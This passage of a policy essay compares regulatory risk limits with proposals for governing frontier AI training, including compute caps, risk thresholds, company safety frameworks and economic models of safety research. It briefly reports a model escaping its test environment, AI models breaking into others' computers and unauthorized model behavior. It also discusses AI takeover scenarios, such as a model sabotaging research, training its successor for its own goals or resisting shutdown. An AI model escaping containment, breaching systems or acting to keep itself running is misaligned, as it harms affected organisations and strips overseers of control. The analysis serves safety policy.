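Under US air law, when a region's pollution exceeds the health limit, EPA classifies the region as "nonattainment", and the state must submit a plan, accept extra restrictions and meet a new deadline. The limit itself does not change. The Paris Agreement has no comparable procedure. A committee can help a country that falls behind but cannot penalize it, and no rule assigns responsibility for removing the excess carbon dioxide. Courts may fill part of the gap, case by case, by ordering governments to cut emissions or pay damages.

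### The step at which cost enters

| Procedure | Judgment made first | Where cost enters |
|---|---|---|
| US air-quality limits | What public health requires | Choice of measures, and deadlines |
| US limits on workplace toxins | Whether the risk is significant | How far to reduce it, up to what the industry can bear |
| British nuclear bands | The most risk one person may face | Below that limit, weighted toward safety |
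| US regulatory review | How to value lives and other benefits | The choice of the limit itself |
| Paris temperature goals | How much warming is dangerous, and to whom | National pledges and choice of measures |
| European human rights rulings | What the state must protect | Choice of measures, and any claim that the burden is disproportionate |

Only regulatory cost-benefit review allows any level of risk as long as total benefits exceed total costs. The other procedures begin with a judgment about protection, but in practice cost usually influences that judgment. British officials started from risks that workers and drivers already accepted, and the German council asked how much expense societies could bear. US air-quality limits differ most in that a company cannot use the expense of compliance to persuade EPA to relax them, though it can ask its state for a variance or Congress for a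 new law. Under the British scheme, an operator can argue about cost only once the risk is below the upper boundary, while in a cost-benefit review it can do so from the start.

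## Setting a risk limit for frontier AI training

Nobody can measure the chance that training a more capable AI model will end in catastrophe, whereas air-quality regulators can measure pollution and nuclear inspectors have decades of reactor records. Most proposals therefore limit something easier to observe, such as computing power or what a model can do, and whoever writes the rule has to judge how closely that measure corresponds to the risk.

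### What a limit can measure

| Form of limit | What it restricts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All work that makes frontier models more capable | Companies may use their computers only to serve customers |
| Compute cap | Computing operations used to train one model | No training run above a set number of operations |
| Compute shares | How a company divides its computing power | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research |
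| Capability threshold | What a model can do | No further training without extra safeguards once a model can help build a biological weapon |
| Risk threshold | Probability and severity of harm | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month |

The examples of a pause, compute shares and a risk threshold come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for US regulation that the forecasting group published in August 2026.

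The measures that are easiest to take are the poorest guides to danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that a company can forecast the computing power for a training run before the run begins, but that this is only a very rough guide to risk. A model's capabilities are a better guide, though the harm also depends on who uses the model and how well society has prepared. Risk estimates measure the danger directly but are the least reliable of the three. The paper proposes using computing power to pick out models that need scrutiny, capabilities to trigger safeguards, and risk thresholds mainly to decide where to set the capability thresholds.

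The best-known compute threshold is in the EU's AI Act, which classes a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as posing "systemic risk". The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer that fulfills these duties may still train a model with a hundred times as many operations. A US executive order, since rescinded, required developers to notify the government and report on their security and tests if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A compute cap would also be set in operations, but it would prohibit training above that number.

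Fixing how a company divides its computing power limits the pace of progress. If customers get 70 percent and safety research gets 25 percent, only 5 percent remains for improving models. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, so the AI Futures Project would require companies to publish their safety research. A company that disguised capability work as safety research would then pay for the computing and share the results with its competitors. But fixed shares delay progress mostly while models are still relatively weak, when the group thinks a delay is least valuable.

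Another option is to restrict which models may help with AI research. The group suggests allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would delay when a model could sabotage the research or train its successor to serve the model's own goals. Anthropic's 14-day wait is the same kind of limit but about a twentieth as long. In November, OpenAI called for limits on superintelligence, which would restrict capability itself. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that these limits would be flexible.

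### Three trade-offs in a risk threshold

Regulators in other industries have chosen acceptable levels of risk by looking at the risks people accept in everyday life, copying other industries, or comparing costs with benefits. Koessler and her co-authors find that most regulators copied and few made a systematic comparison. Copying offers little guidance because regulators' limits vary widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the yearly probability they accept ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. AI's benefits may also be unlike those of any other industry, so the researchers think a systematic cost-benefit analysis may be necessary. Such an analysis would have to settle three moral trade-offs.

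The first is between harms and benefits. To set how much benefit society should receive for each death it risks, shipping regulators used the ratio from aviation, with company revenue as the measure of benefit. That would work badly for AI, because many of its possible benefits, such as scientific advances, may never appear in a company's revenue.

The second concerns the cost of reducing the risk. A regulator can set a looser threshold where safety is expensive. Alternatively, it can set an upper limit regardless of cost and consider cost only below that limit, as British nuclear regulators do.

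The third is how to act when all the estimates are uncertain. People lose benefits for nothing if the threshold is too strict, and some of them may die if it is too loose. Koessler and her co-authors favor a larger safety margin the more serious and irreversible the harm. Some regulators are also especially averse to large accidents. The Dutch rule for nuclear plants allows a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 of an accident that kills 10 people, but only 1 in 10 million of one that kills 100, so an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times less likely. Extended to 8 billion deaths, the rule would allow a yearly chance of about 1 in 60 billion trillion. No developer could show that it met such a limit, and the Dutch regulators never meant the rule for extinction.

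This approach puts the choice of a limit inside a cost-benefit analysis, but it doesn't let companies repeat the analysis whenever they want to exceed the limit. Benefits count when a regulator defines the threshold. A developer whose model exceeds the unacceptable level can't then cite the model's benefits as an excuse. The order matters because companies have strong incentives to decide, after seeing a risk estimate, that the risk is acceptable. (A threshold fixed in advance gives them a reason to produce a low estimate instead.)

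People who hold the limit-first view could still object that the threshold comes from adding up gains and losses. Koessler and her co-authors acknowledge that risk thresholds draw mainly on utility. They suggest that regulators can build other principles into the design of the thresholds, and cite US gas facilities, which must meet stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. They also recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions but not determine them for now, because risk estimates are so poor. A company could then exceed its threshold, notify its board and go ahead, so the threshold protects people only if the board is willing to refuse.

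### Who should decide

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The survey was a joint project of researchers at Oxford University, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization.

| Question | Answer | Average rating |
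|---|---|---|
| Who should set thresholds? | Panels of governments, companies, researchers and affected people | 1.08 |
| | Governments and AI companies | −0.03 |
| | Governments alone | −0.42 |
| | AI companies alone | −1.43 |
| What should justify a risk threshold? | Expert opinion | 0.63 |
| | Thresholds in other industries | 0.61 |
| | Cost-benefit analysis | 0.59 |
| | Risks people accept in everyday life | −0.02 |

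The experts had much clearer views on who should set risk thresholds than on how to set them. They strongly opposed leaving the decision to companies, and one of the statements they agreed with most (1.54) was that conflicts of interest can influence the choice of thresholds. But they rated three different methods almost equally, and only the third compares the costs of safety with its benefits.

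They also supported something close to the British nuclear scheme. They agreed that risk above some level should be unacceptable (1.25), and that below it companies should add safeguards unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit (0.90). The average response was exactly zero on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a model's release. Many experts who want an upper limit are therefore not convinced that exceeding it should automatically block a release, mainly because they don't trust current risk estimates.

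The survey has several limitations. Its organizers invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's own network of AI experts, and almost half of those who gave a location were in the United States or Britain. The organizers didn't ask whether thresholds are a good way to govern AI. The answers also predate the incidents of 2026, in which AI models broke into other organizations' computers.

### One percent a month

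The AI Futures Project thinks a risk threshold would be the best kind of limit if governments could run it well. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that each company causes an existential catastrophe over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require the company to keep that average below the limit. A company could then be allowed to move faster if it made its systems safer, for instance by using a less efficient design that is easier to monitor.

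The group's example of a limit, 1 percent per company per month, rests on three assumptions:

- At full speed, it would take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all mental work. The chance of an irreversible AI takeover would be 75 percent.
- Regulation could lower that chance to about 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China.
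- Three companies would be working at the frontier.

The proposal doesn't show how these figures lead to 1 percent, but the calculation is easy to rebuild. Let *h* be the hazard for each company in each month and *M* the number of months. If the companies' risks are independent, the total chance of a takeover is

1 − (1 − *h*)³ᴹ

Three companies working for 18 months add up to 54 company-months. With *h* at 1 percent, the total risk is 42 percent, close to the group's 40 percent. A total risk of 75 percent over the same period corresponds to an *h* of about 2.5 percent, so the limit would cut each company's monthly hazard by roughly 60 percent.

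The total risk depends on how long the transition lasts. Regulation is meant to slow development, but if it stretched the transition from 18 months to 30, a monthly hazard of 1 percent per company would add up to a total risk of 60 percent. To keep the total at 40 percent, the monthly limit would have to fall to about 0.57 percent. A government that cares about the total risk therefore has to cap the total as well as the monthly rate, or lower the monthly limit as the transition gets longer. The 1 percent is an average. The AI Futures Project expects the early months to be safer than the later ones, so it would set the maximum for a single month higher.

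The source of the 40 percent figure matters more for the choice between the rival views. The group suggests setting the target at what the United States could achieve on its own if other countries don't regulate adequately. The United States could respond in kind if China adopted similar rules, and relax the limit if China sped up. The group estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, so acting alone could gain a year at most. An international agreement could gain years or even decades, and could presumably reduce the risk much further. Yet the same people would be at risk in each case, with the same claims to protection.

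The proposal therefore resembles the US feasibility rule for toxic substances at work, except that the limit depends on what competition between countries allows. There is a good argument for this, because a stricter American rule might leave people in more danger if it handed the lead to a less careful developer. But the argument shows at most that 1 percent a month is the best a government can do alone, not that anyone may impose that risk on other people. The AI Futures Project offers its numbers only as an example and says it is highly uncertain about them. A total risk of 40 percent would pass Bostrom's simplest test for people now alive but, if a takeover meant extinction, would exceed Growiec and Prettner's strictest limit more than a hundredfold.

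Assessors would also have to agree on what counts as a takeover. Defining it by a late event, such as the deaths of more than a billion people, would be clear, but by then governments may have lost the power to intervene. An earlier event, such as a chief executive losing the ability to switch off the company's own data center, would leave more time but be harder to agree on. It is also unclear whether companies could keep within a monthly ceiling.

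### Aviation's standard and a complete halt

The AI Futures Project calls its limit of one percent a month "enormously high" and compares it with aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a 1-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. One percent a month is about 14 in a million per hour, roughly 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the outcome would be far worse than a plane crash.

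The comparison with aviation is useful as a warning, but aviation's risk limit can't be applied directly to AI. Passengers choose to fly, while most of the people AI developers put at risk have not agreed to it, which argues for a stricter limit. But aircraft engineers can also draw on a long record of failures and test each part many times. AI developers have no comparable record, so none could currently demonstrate that it met even aviation's limit, and a government that imposed that limit on frontier AI would in practice be ordering a halt.

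The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. If they are right about the probability, a halt passes almost any cost-benefit test, including Bostrom's, and the case for it doesn't need a special theory of what people are owed.

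Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent needs a different argument for a halt. She has to claim that nobody may impose that risk on everyone, however large the benefits. The arguments from consent and rights partly support this claim, but a ban on all imposed risk would also forbid driving, so she has to explain why extinction is a special case. She could say that no future benefit can compensate the victims, because no one would be left to receive it. A defender of the cost-benefit view would answer that a halt may also lead to deaths, if it delays medical treatments.

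The two camps agree on more than their different final goals would suggest. The AI Futures Project's simplest option is a temporary pause, which it recommends until the government can supervise further training. Its members disagree about whether to start aggressive limits immediately, but they are confident that such limits would be good by the time AI can fully automate software engineering.

### What the companies have promised

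*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes the standard procedure, in which an organization decides how much risk it will accept before measuring it. AI companies have mostly not taken that first step. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For defining how much risk they would tolerate, Meta scored 22 percent, OpenAI 16 percent, xAI 13 percent, and the other nine below 10 percent.

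None of the twelve companies specified both a severity of harm and the highest probability of that harm it would accept. OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gave no probability. xAI specified more than 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, but only for misuse. Google DeepMind described warning levels for models that pursue the wrong goals but set no criteria for acceptable risk from them. None of the companies documented how it had chosen its risk tolerance.

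Their commitments to stop were also weak. Four companies shared the highest score, 50 percent, and most of the others scored 25 percent or less. OpenAI promised to halt development when a model reached its "critical" capability level without adequate safeguards. xAI said only that it "may" temporarily shut a system down.

These scores measure what the companies wrote. A company may be more or less careful in practice than its policy requires, and Stelling and her co-authors acknowledge that scoring involves judgment. The wording of the policies increasingly matters in law. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own policy. A violation is hard to prove if the policy contains no number and few firm promises, so the law gives companies a reason to stay vague.

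### Judging risk by what competitors do

Some companies also reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor is less careful. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six policies, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, refer explicitly or implicitly to a competitor's models in assessing risk. Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's added risk "would be small". OpenAI set more conditions. It would first have to confirm the facts rigorously, judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, announce the change, and remain more protective than the competitor.

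The reasoning resembles a cost-benefit judgment. If a terrorist can already get the same help from another company's model, an expensive safeguard may prevent little harm, and the company could spend the money on something more useful. Such a clause also protects the company from losing customers to a less scrupulous competitor, though none of the policies gives this as a reason.

Williams and her co-authors object that the conditions for the argument rarely hold. A company can't easily find out how capable a competitor's model is or what safeguards it has. A terrorist may not know that the other model exists, or may get more from using the two together. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, increase with the number of people who use a poorly protected model. Each dangerous system also adds another way that loss of control could happen.

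The risk that another AI system adds depends on how dangerous the others already are. Suppose two companies each have an independent 1 percent chance of losing control of an AI. A third company with the same chance raises the probability that at least one loses control from about 2 to 3 percent, so it adds nearly its full risk. If each company has a 50 percent chance, the third raises that probability from 75 to 87.5 percent, which is only a quarter of its own risk. A company's claim that it adds little risk is therefore most accurate when the risk from the others is already high. The calculation also assumes that the other companies won't change what they do, although they may be using the same excuse.

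This can lower standards across the industry. One careless company may lead all the others to relax their safeguards, or each may accept an increase in risk that looks harmless on its own until the total is large. Koessler and her co-authors warned in 2024 that companies might behave recklessly partly because they expected their competitors to do so.

Comparing risks in this way also conflicts with how the law often treats people who cause harm together. Williams and her co-authors describe a worker who breathes asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to kill him. Each mine's operator could argue that protecting him would have made no difference, but some courts would hold all five liable. If people have a right to protection, a company still owes it to them when other companies fail to provide it.

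The Anthropic policy that Stelling and her co-authors scored committed the company to pausing the training of more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This change makes the public's protection depend on the size of Anthropic's lead, so the protection is weakest when the race is close.

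### Why companies paused in 2026

Both companies nonetheless slowed down later that year.

| Decision | Stated reason | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses frontier training, August | An unreleased model had escaped its test environment | Response to an incident, with no published risk limit |
| OpenAI pauses training of its latest models, September | It needed to be confident in additional safeguards | An internal standard that it did not quantify |
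| OpenAI halts the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | It had to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behavior | A cost-benefit judgment |
| Anthropic delays pre-training, November | Its alignment and security did not meet the standard it wanted for the next model | An internal standard that it did not quantify |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones | To keep a new model from immediately speeding up work on the next | Precaution, with competition probably limiting the length |

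OpenAI's August pause came after a failure had already happened. The company said it paused some of its training for two weeks, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that it also moved resources toward safety. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training its latest models only once it was confident in its extra safeguards. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra among the year's incidents. That decision limited who could use a model that already existed.

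Anthropic's delay comes closest to a fixed limit, because the company made ending it depend on meeting a standard and, by Amodei's account, was not responding to an incident. Amodei said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. It moved dozens of engineers from improving models to work such as safety and monitoring, began moving more than 100 other employees, and repaired over 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems. Smaller-scale research continued, which will make up for some of the lost time. But the company hasn't published a measurable standard, so when training starts, outsiders can't check whether the company has met its standard.

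Competition also influenced how long Anthropic was willing to wait. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the gap between the 14-day wait and the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends to pressure from investors and competitors. The news agency's interpretation is plausible, since Anthropic had first sold shares to the public only eleven days earlier, and a company that waits three months alone could lose much of its lead.

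According to KTVU, Amodei gives three reasons for continuing to build AI: authoritarian states must not develop it first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. The third comes closest to a risk limit, because he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He doesn't say how likely a catastrophe would have to be to change his mind.

The federal law he proposes would take part of this judgment away from companies. They would have to assess risks before each new training run, before using a model internally, and before selling it. But as UA.News describes the plan, the regulator's power to forbid a dangerous model would apply to its release. That power would not have prevented the escape that led to OpenAI's August pause, because the model had never been released.

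## Finding the cheapest way to keep a limit

A government that has set a limit still has to decide who should cut how much, and when. It can use cost-effectiveness analysis to decide this without putting a price on the harm. Economists developed the method in detail for greenhouse gases, and in 2026 they began to apply similar reasoning to AI companies.

### The cost of the last tonne

The marginal abatement cost is the cost of preventing one more tonne of emissions. It usually rises as cuts get deeper, though some early cuts, such as insulating a drafty building, save more money than they cost.

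Suppose a country with two emitting sectors must cut its emissions by 100 tonnes. The *q*-th tonne costs $*q* to prevent in sector A and $3*q* in sector B. In the totals below, these costs rise smoothly.

| Cut in A | Cut in B | Cost of the last tonne in A | Cost of the last tonne in B | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tonnes | 50 tonnes | $50 | $150 | $5,000 |
| 75 tonnes | 25 tonnes | $75 | $75 | $3,750 |
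| 100 tonnes | none | $100 | none | $5,000 |

With an even split, sector B spends $150 on its last tonne of cuts, while sector A could cut another tonne for about $50. Shifting that cut from B to A saves roughly $100, and the country can keep saving this way until the last tonne costs the same in both sectors. A tax of $75 per tonne has the same result, because each sector will cut emissions as long as doing so costs less than the tax.

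Those who can cut emissions most cheaply may not be those who ought to pay. Suppose the government makes each sector responsible for cutting 50 tonnes but lets them trade. Sector B then pays sector A $75 a tonne to make 25 tonnes of B's cuts. Trading lowers A's net cost from $1,250 to $937.50 and B's from $3,750 to $2,812.50. Similarly, a rich country that owes a large cut could meet part of it by paying for cuts in a poor one, provided those cuts would not have happened anyway.

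*Addressing Climate Change through Price and Non-Price Interventions* (Stiglitz, 2019) gives the standard argument for charging one carbon price everywhere. Carbon dioxide stays in the air so long that a tonne does about the same damage no matter who emits it, where or when. But the argument assumes that markets otherwise work well. Tenants whose landlord chooses the boiler can't respond to a higher gas price by replacing it, so they pay more and emit almost as much. Joseph Stiglitz recounts that an international commission he led with Nicholas Stern in 2017 departed from the single price for such reasons. It called for explicit price trajectories alongside other policies.

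Timing also complicates the rule. Rebuilding a railway network takes decades, so a country that works through all its cheaper measures first may start rebuilding too late to meet its target.

### A carbon price derived from a target

A target-consistent carbon price is the price that would meet a chosen emissions target at the lowest cost. *Keep climate policy focused on the social cost of carbon* (Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a path of prices that match the estimated marginal abatement cost in each year until the country meets the target. The British government has used such prices to assess climate policies since 2009.

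An official who uses a target-consistent price of $75 a tonne approves a measure that prevents emissions for $60 a tonne and rejects one that costs $90. An official who uses the social cost of carbon compares the cost of each measure with the damage a tonne of emissions does. If that damage is $50, she rejects both measures, and if it is $200, she approves both.

Stern and Stiglitz want the United States to use target-consistent prices as well. *The Social Cost of Carbon, Risk, Distribution, Market Failures* (Stern and Stiglitz, 2021) argues that standard models systematically overestimate the costs of climate action and underestimate its benefits, partly because they neglect extreme risks and the effects on poor people. If economists can't estimate the damage credibly, science and moral judgment should set the goal, and economists should work out how to reach it. The Roosevelt Institute's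 *A Social Cost of Carbon Consistent with a Net-Zero Climate Goal* adds that a government that has pledged net-zero emissions will reject measures it needs to keep the pledge if it assesses policies with a much lower carbon price than the pledge requires.

Aldy and his co-authors, four American economists, reply that a target-consistent price estimates cost and contains no information about benefits. It depends on the target politicians have chosen, so it would have been zero under the first Trump administration, which had no emissions target. The economists also object that US law often requires agencies to consider benefits. In 2008, for instance, a federal court ruled that fuel economy standards must account for the benefit of cutting carbon dioxide.

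The price also depends on forecasts of policy and technology. British analysts assumed that Britain would buy some of its reductions abroad after 2030, which lowered the price considerably. In the two-sector example, if the government expects to buy reductions abroad for $40 a tonne, the price falls from $75 to $40, and the two sectors cut only 53 tonnes. If nobody then sells the other 47 tonnes, the country misses its target after years of rejecting measures it needed. Many models hold warming to 1.5°C by assuming that power stations around the world will burn plants and store the carbon dioxide underground. Aldy and his co-authors cite a range of $135 to $5,500 per tonne for the price needed to meet that limit, a factor of about 40. By comparison, the social cost of carbon in DICE-2023 varied by a factor of 15 when Barrage and Nordhaus changed only the discount rate.

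Kaufman, Barron and colleagues (2020), in *A near-term to net zero alternative to the social cost of carbon*, address part of this problem by estimating only the near-term carbon prices needed to meet a net-zero target. Their method relies less on guesses about technology in 2050, but it still takes the target as given.

Aldy and his co-authors also object that a target-consistent price depends on each country's own target. If every country instead used the same estimate of global damage, the last tonne cut would cost about the same everywhere, and the world would reduce emissions cheaply. Countries with different targets will have different prices, so one may reject a measure that costs $30 while another pays $75 for the same reduction.

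This is a good argument for trade between countries, but the objection about politics is weaker now than it was in 2021. Aldy and his co-authors expected then that a sound scientific process would make the social cost of carbon hard for a hostile administration to undercut. In 2025, the White House told agencies to avoid almost all use of it, so neither price can stay in use without political support. The objection that the price depends on the chosen target is correct. People who hold the limit-first view want it to, but they can't then cite the price as evidence that the target is right.

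### How much to cut now

Choosing a discount rate is still a moral choice even after everyone accepts the target. Suppose a country must cut 100 tonnes, some now and the rest in 30 years, and the *q*-th tonne costs $*q* at either date. The cheapest plan makes the last tonne cost the same at both dates after discounting, so the carbon price has to rise each year at the discount rate. The table compares no discounting with the rates that Stern and Nordhaus used.

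| Discount rate | Cut now | Cut in 30 years | Carbon price now | Cost now | Cost in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 tonnes | 50 tonnes | $50 | $1,250 | $1,250 |
| 1.4% | 40 tonnes | 60 tonnes | $40 | $789 | $1,817 |
| 5.5% | 17 tonnes | 83 tonnes | $17 | $140 | $3,469 |

All three plans keep the same limit, but they divide the burden very differently between generations, depending on the moral judgments in the Ramsey formula.

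Raising the discount rate from 1.4 to 5.5 percent saves people today $649 and costs people in 30 years an extra $1,652. The later group benefits only if somebody invests the $649 for them, which would grow to about $3,200 at 5.5 percent.

### An AI company under two promises

An AI company must also divide a scarce resource, its computing power. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Li Gan, 2026) models a company whose total computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, the company uses 50 percent of its computing power to develop more capable models, 5 percent to do safety research and 45 percent to serve customers.

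Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, supposes that a regulator makes two promises about this company. The first is that the monthly hazard of an irreversible loss of human control will stay below a ceiling. The second, meant to stop a rival from taking the lead, is that the company will reach each level of capability at most 12 months later than it would at full speed.

Most of the numbers come from the AI Futures Project's example, in which the dangerous period of development lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Gan's ceiling is 0.0492 a month for the three leading companies together, or about 1.6 percent for each.

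In the model, part of the hazard comes from operating a capable system and adds up with every month of use. The rest comes from training a stronger one and adds up with every gain in capability. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later hazards by the same proportion. Nobody knows how productive this research is, so Gan asks how productive it must be for the regulator to keep both promises:

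1. Without any safety knowledge, merely operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. If that lasted a month, the chance of catastrophe would be about 94 percent.
2. The ceiling is 0.0492, so safety research has to reduce this hazard 57-fold. That takes about 5.8 halvings.
3. If research is as productive as Gan assumes and uses all the company's computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months. The halvings together take about 17.2 months.
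4. The company has 30 months, the 18 months of full-speed development plus the permitted delay of 12.
5. Safety research must therefore be at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, times as productive as assumed.

If research is only half as productive as assumed, the halvings take more than 34 months, and the regulator cannot keep both promises and would have to relax one. Even 0.57 is too low in practice, because the calculation assumes that all the computing power goes to safety research, leaving none for building the final model.

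### Safety research first

Gan then looks for a plan that works. In this plan, the company stops developing more capable models for up to 12 months and puts all its computing power into safety research. It then resumes its original development path, with every milestone delayed by the length of the stop. After a 12-month stop, its computing power has quadrupled, so the research it originally planned takes 12.5 percent of the total instead of 50 percent. It can use the rest for safety research or to serve customers.

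| Plan | Lowest productivity that keeps both promises (1 = as assumed) | Risk of catastrophe at the assumed productivity | Value of services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Exceeds the ceiling as assumed | 75% | None |
| 12 months of safety research, then 5% for safety | 1.08 | 9% | 4.7% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% for safety | 1.00 | 8% | 4.1% |
| 12 months of safety research, then 87.5% for safety | 0.69 | 2% | 13% |

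The most cautious plan works even if research is only 0.69 times as productive as assumed, in which case the risk is 8 percent. Gan compares this with the 75 percent risk at full speed, which probably understates the gain, since less productive research would also make full speed more dangerous. If research is between 0.57 and 0.69 times as productive as assumed, he can't tell whether any plan would work.

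Under this plan, customers would get no service for the first 30 months. The five-year loss is still only 13 percent because services become far more valuable as models improve and computing power grows. Over the first two years, customers would lose all the value of their services under this plan and about half under the 7.5-month plan.

If research is as productive as assumed, the 7.5-month plan is the lowest-cost plan of this type that keeps both promises. It leaves an 8 percent risk, four times the 2 percent under the most cautious plan. To get down to 2 percent, customers would lose about another 9 percent of five-year services. Gan never converts risk into money, so he can't say whether that would be worthwhile. He looks for the lowest cost, so a plan gets no credit for reducing the hazard below the ceiling.

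In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks where the computing power for safety research should come from. As with the two sectors, the better source is the one where less is lost for the same reduction in hazard. Taking computing power from customers reduces the services they receive now. Taking it from capability research delays both better models and the point at which the company can switch its development computers to serving customers. In Gan's main case, customers are the better source if they would receive more than about 64 percent of the computing power once development ends. Below that share, capability research is the better source. Taking 11.5 percent of the services customers would receive during the dangerous period, mostly at the start, lowers the risk from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any milestone.

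### What the ceiling leaves open

The two promises guarantee much less than these results suggest. If the hazard stayed exactly at the ceiling for all 30 months, the total risk would be

1 − *e*^(−0.0492 × 30) ≈ 77%

That is slightly more than the risk at full speed. The ceiling without the deadline would guarantee even less.

A company can also comply with much less effort. It can develop at full speed until the hazard reaches the ceiling, then slow down just enough to stay there and move the freed computing power into safety research. In Gan's simulation, such a company keeps both promises at the assumed productivity but still runs a 64.5 percent risk of catastrophe. He notes that a regulator could instead cap the total hazard.

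Gan says his inputs are judgments. He derives the assumed productivity from the AI Futures Project's view that regulation could lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent, and he treats that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause in the growth of computing power.

Gan sets the ceiling at the level where the lazy company would use up exactly the permitted 12 months. He doesn't derive it from what a company owes the people it endangers, either. When he lowers the full-speed risk to 25, 10 or 5 percent, the required productivity stays at 0.57, but only because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. At 5 percent, the ceiling for all three companies together is 0.0018 a month. If the dangerous stretch lasts 36 months instead of 18, the required productivity falls to 0.50, and the most cautious plan gives up 43 percent of five-year services.

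The plans also assume that knowledge gained from early models protects people from later ones. If half of that knowledge loses its value, the most cautious plan needs research to be 1.07 times as productive as assumed. This loss would also make Bostrom's case for pausing late, when researchers can study a nearly finished system, more relevant. If safety research also triples in productivity as models improve, the best time to start a 12-month pause moves from the beginning to about month nine. The later start lowers the total risk only from 30 to 27 percent, and it can't undo an earlier breach of the ceiling.

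### Fixing the price or the quantity

A regulator usually must choose a rule before it knows what compliance will cost. Weitzman, who formulated the dismal theorem, analyzed this choice in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). Suppose every cut in the two-sector example turns out to cost 50 percent more than the government expected.

| Rule set in advance | Tonnes cut | Cost of the last tonne | Total cost of cuts |
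|---|---|---|---|
| Tax of $75 per tonne | 67 | $75 | $2,500 |
| Required cut of 100 tonnes, with trading | 100 | $112.50 | $5,625 |
| The same, but companies may pay $100 per tonne instead of cutting | 89 | $100 | $4,444 |

The tax fixes what companies pay to cut the last tonne but lets emissions vary, and the required cut does the reverse. If every tonne does $75 of damage, the tax gives the efficient result, and the required cut makes companies spend $625 more on the last 33 tonnes than cutting them is worth. If the damage jumps when the country misses 100 tonnes, the tax could be disastrous. In general, a regulator should fix the price when the benefit of another unit changes more slowly than its cost, and the quantity when the benefit changes faster.

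Carbon dioxide accumulates over centuries, so one year's emissions hardly affect the damage from an additional tonne. This favors a tax from year to year. A limit on total warming favors a fixed quantity over the long run, and a government can combine the two by raising its tax whenever emissions are too high. The option to pay $100 protects companies from extreme costs, but emissions then exceed the limit by 11 tonnes. Anyone who thinks people have a right to the full 100 tonnes of cuts would have to require someone to make the remaining 11.

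Gan draws the same contrast for AI. Under a ceiling on hazard, the delay varies with the productivity of safety research. The lazy company that slows down only at the ceiling would need a delay of 25 months if research were half as productive as assumed, and 52 months if it were a quarter as productive. A rule that reserves fixed shares of computing power for customers and safety research always causes a 12-month delay in Gan's version, and the risk varies instead.

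Each rule can raise the total risk if safety research is unproductive enough. If research achieves nothing, the fixed shares raise the risk by about 5 percentage points, because slower development keeps dangerous models in use for longer. If research is a quarter as productive as assumed, the fixed shares lower the risk by 15 points, but the lazy company under the ceiling has a risk 20 points higher than at full speed. Its monthly hazard is lower, but the hazard lasts so many more months that the total risk is higher. These comparisons assume that the full-speed risk is 75 percent whatever the productivity. When Gan holds the danger of the models fixed instead, halving the productivity raises the full-speed risk to about 94 percent, and the ceiling lowers it to 88 percent but causes a 33-month delay.

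A ceiling on hazard would in practice limit only the hazard that assessors estimate, so an overly optimistic assessor could approve a dangerous model that appears to comply. This weakens the case for such a ceiling, which Weitzman's rule might seem to favor because the harm from a catastrophe is so large.

### Speed limits that change with the evidence

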